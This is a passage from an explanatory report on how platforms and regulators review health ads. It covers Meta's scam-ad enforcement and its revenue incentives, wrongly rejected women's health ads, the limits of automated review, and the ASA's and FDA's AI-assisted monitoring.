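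*Facebook has a health scam problem* (The Star, 2026) reports that Reset Tech's researchers described Meta's enforcement as "inconsistent, retroactive and delayed" and found that offending accounts often stayed online. A Meta spokesperson said the company had removed the ads. But in an earlier investigation of supplement ads, Reset Tech found that Meta removed the ads and left the advertisers' pages active, so those pages could advertise again. Meta also deleted the ads from its Ad Library, which made the campaign harder to study.

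These audits show that many bad ads passed review, but they can't give a miss rate either. The researchers searched for suspicious products, so their counts leave out misleading ads for ordinary ones. The archives also exclude similar ads that Meta blocked.

Sellers may have preferred Facebook for reasons other than its ad review, so the counts don't show that Google's review is 170 times better than Meta's. But an internal Meta review from April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

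The United States has less systematic evidence, as its public archives hold less. Thousands of MEDVi ads with invented doctors ran on Meta. In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general wrote to Meta to complain about ads that promised drastic weight loss without adequately disclosing the risks. They argued that these ads broke Meta's own rules (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025).

TikTok told *The New York Times* that it removes ads with false health claims, while Meta labels AI-generated ads, according to EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*.

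### Rejected women's health ads

The Center for Intimacy Justice, a US advocacy group, has documented the opposite error, wrongly rejecting ads. For its first report, in January 2022, it studied 60 businesses offering products or services for needs such as menopause, pelvic pain and fertility. Facebook had rejected ads from all 60, according to the trade publication MM+M. The group and the physical-therapy startup Origin also surveyed 42 of the companies. Half said Facebook had suspended their entire account at least temporarily, Marketing Brew (2022) reported. Facebook most often cited its policy on adult products when rejecting the ads.

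A second report, in 2025, drew on 159 businesses, nonprofits and content creators. Femtech Insider gives the results by platform:

| Platform | Respondents reporting a problem |
|---|---|
| Meta | 84% of businesses and 76% of nonprofits had ads rejected |
| Google | 66% had ads rejected |
| TikTok | 48% had ads rejected |
| Amazon | 64% had product listings removed |

These are shares of organizations, not of ads, so a company that had one of its 1,000 ads rejected counts the same as a company that had all of them rejected. Companies with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and the research was supported by Frida, a maternal health brand that has campaigned on the issue for years. The survey also didn't assess whether the rejected ads were supported by evidence, so some of the rejections may have been right.

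The center's comparison with men's products is stronger evidence. The center found that Meta rejected ads for women's health products as "Adult Products" but ran overtly sexual ads for men's products. Content with words such as "breast" and "vagina" was also more likely to be treated as explicit, according to Context's *Google, Meta, others accused of blocking health content*. Google required clinical terms that fewer people search for, so even an approved ad might not reach the women it was meant for.

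Meta rejected an ad from Midi Health, a telehealth company for women, that read "Testosterone to improve intimacy?" and offered "Personalized care for better s*x". Meta objected to the asterisk because it doesn't let advertisers use symbols to disguise words. Midi says Meta would also have rejected the word without the asterisk, according to MediaPost's *Midi Health Takes On Meta Over Rejected Women's Sexual Health Ads*.

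Midi's headline probably implies that testosterone improves women's sex lives, a claim that needs good evidence under the FTC's standard. Meta's stated reason for blocking the ad was unrelated to evidence. If Midi has the evidence, Meta blocked a supported claim over its spelling. If it doesn't, a reworded ad with the same claim might have passed.

### Why review catches words better than missing evidence

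Suppose 100 sellers submit the same line for a joint supplement:

> Clinically proven to improve joint flexibility.

Suppose 100 ads make the same health claim in the same words, and 30 of the sellers have a good trial to support it. Software that reads only the ads must treat all 100 alike, so it will either approve 70 unsupported claims or block 30 supported ones. A better language model wouldn't solve this, because the ads don't contain the information that separates the two groups.

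A better model can still help in some cases. It can flag any promise that a supplement will cure diabetes, however the seller words it, because no supplement does. It might also identify ingredients that have no published trials. That would be a good reason to ask the seller for evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the seller has none.

An advertiser's account history can help identify unsupported claims, since sellers who lie about cures often lie about other things. But it is little help with an established company that has one poor study. Some advertisers also disguise their claims or hide the real sales page from reviewers, so even ads that use forbidden words get through.

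### Regulators that monitor ads with AI

A regulator can ask the advertiser for its evidence. The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system processed 28 million ads in 2023 and about 60 million in 2025, according to the ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives*. The regulator's data science work identified 68 of the 298 cases (23%) that led to published rulings in 2025.

The ASA's work led advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 ads that year. This figure includes the results of handling more than 40,000 complaints, so it doesn't measure the AI system's performance. The ASA appears to count only 399 of these ads as unrelated to prescription-only medicines.

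UK rules forbid advertising prescription-only medicines to the public, so the ASA can ban such ads without seeing a trial. The ASA's *Annual Report 2025* describes a banned ad that showed part of an injection pen and offered a discount on a "once-a-week" treatment. The ASA ruled that such hints can advertise a prescription drug even if the ad never names it. Software can learn to find pictures of injection pens much more easily than it can learn to assess a study.

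Supplement cases take more judgment. In November 2025 the ASA's AI system led it to ads for Polybiotics, a supplement for women with the hormonal condition polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS). The ads promised more regular periods and clearer skin, and featured the company's founder, a doctor who has PCOS herself.

The company told the ASA that an outside marketing agency had written the copy, but it accepted responsibility and withdrew the claims. It had also cited a 2006 study and a 2016 book chapter to support what it said about the ratio of two ingredients. The ASA's *Polybiotics Ltd* (2026), published in March, upheld all three objections:

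- The ads claimed to treat a disease.
- They made health claims that weren't on the official British list.
- They tied health claims to a doctor's recommendation, which UK rules don't allow for supplements.

The ASA didn't have to judge the quality of the two publications, because the UK allows only authorised health claims. In the United States, the FTC would have had to assess the evidence.

A ruling doesn't always change the advertiser's behavior. In August 2025 the ASA ruled against five supplement brands over Meta ads that its system had helped to find, some with phrases such as "natural GLP-1". The brands included Inno Supps, according to Ingredients Network's *ASA bans UK supplement ads over GLP-1 weight loss claims* (2025). By November, Inno Supps had new ads on Meta, including one with a five-star review from someone who "even lost 11 lbs". The ASA upheld three more objections in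 *The Clean Supps LLC*. In December it banned ads by four other supplement brands after an AI-assisted sweep of health ads, according to Marketing Beat's *ASA bans ads for prostate supplement and home-testing kits* (2025).

The ASA also depends on the companies whose ads it monitors. In 2025 Google and Meta committed to giving it better access to their ad libraries over several years.

#### The FDA's announcement

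On September 9, 2025, the FDA announced a crackdown on misleading drug ads and said it was already using AI and other tools to monitor and review them. The agency had sent drug companies one warning letter about advertising in 2023 and none in 2024, after sending more than a hundred a year in the past.

Enforcement then rose sharply. The FDA sent more than 200 letters about prescription drug promotion in 2025, and the year's total for pharmaceutical advertising was the highest in nearly 25 years, according to King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Of the 74 letters to drug manufacturers, only five came before the announcement.

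It isn't clear how much AI had to do with this. Forty-two of those 74 letters were about television ads, which are hard to miss, and manufacturers already have to send the FDA their promotional material. Mondaq's *HHS and FDA Attempt to Crackdown on Deceptive DTC Rx Drug Advertising* points out that the agency didn't explain how the new tools work or how they differ from its earlier monitoring. Many experienced staff had also left the office that reviews drug ads. That office posted only ten letters in the first quarter of 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026).

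The FDA has an advantage over the platforms and the ASA in checking ads for approved drugs, because it has already reviewed the manufacturers' trials. In several of its 2025 letters, the FDA objected to claims based on studies without a control group, a flaw that nobody could find by reading the ad alone. The FDA has no comparable trial records for most supplements.

### Does revenue weaken enforcement?

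Platforms earn money from the ads that review is supposed to stop. The Reuters documents contain the most direct evidence that this affected decisions, at least at Meta. In a November 2024 document, staff calculated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, and that this was almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. According to the same document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

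A document from February 2025 barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. The figure also covered revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake, which any business would want to keep down.

Stone said the higher prices for suspected fraudsters were meant to make them less competitive in Meta's ad auctions, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, objects that "a scammer's penalty is Meta's profit". The penalty could reduce scam ads while Meta keeps most of its revenue from them. For example, if it raised the price of scam ads by 40% and cut their number by 30%, Meta's revenue from them would fall by only 2%.

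In 2024 Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then paused the team's work and disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of ads that broke Meta's rules in a month. When asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies responsible, an employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

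Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He also said that the May figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. It reported removing more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 and a 58% drop in user reports of such ads over 18 months. But the 134 million, like Google's 8.3 billion, doesn't show how many ads Meta missed. The drop from 19% to 9% suggests that Meta could have blocked many more bad ads with methods it already had. Concern about revenue probably weakened its enforcement against scams.

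The case is weaker for unsupported health claims by ordinary sellers, which the Reuters articles don't discuss separately. Even a platform that didn't care about revenue wouldn't know which of the 100 joint supplement sellers had a trial supporting their claims. It could ask them, but each request would delay a sale and require someone qualified to read the answer, so a platform that puts revenue first has little reason to ask.
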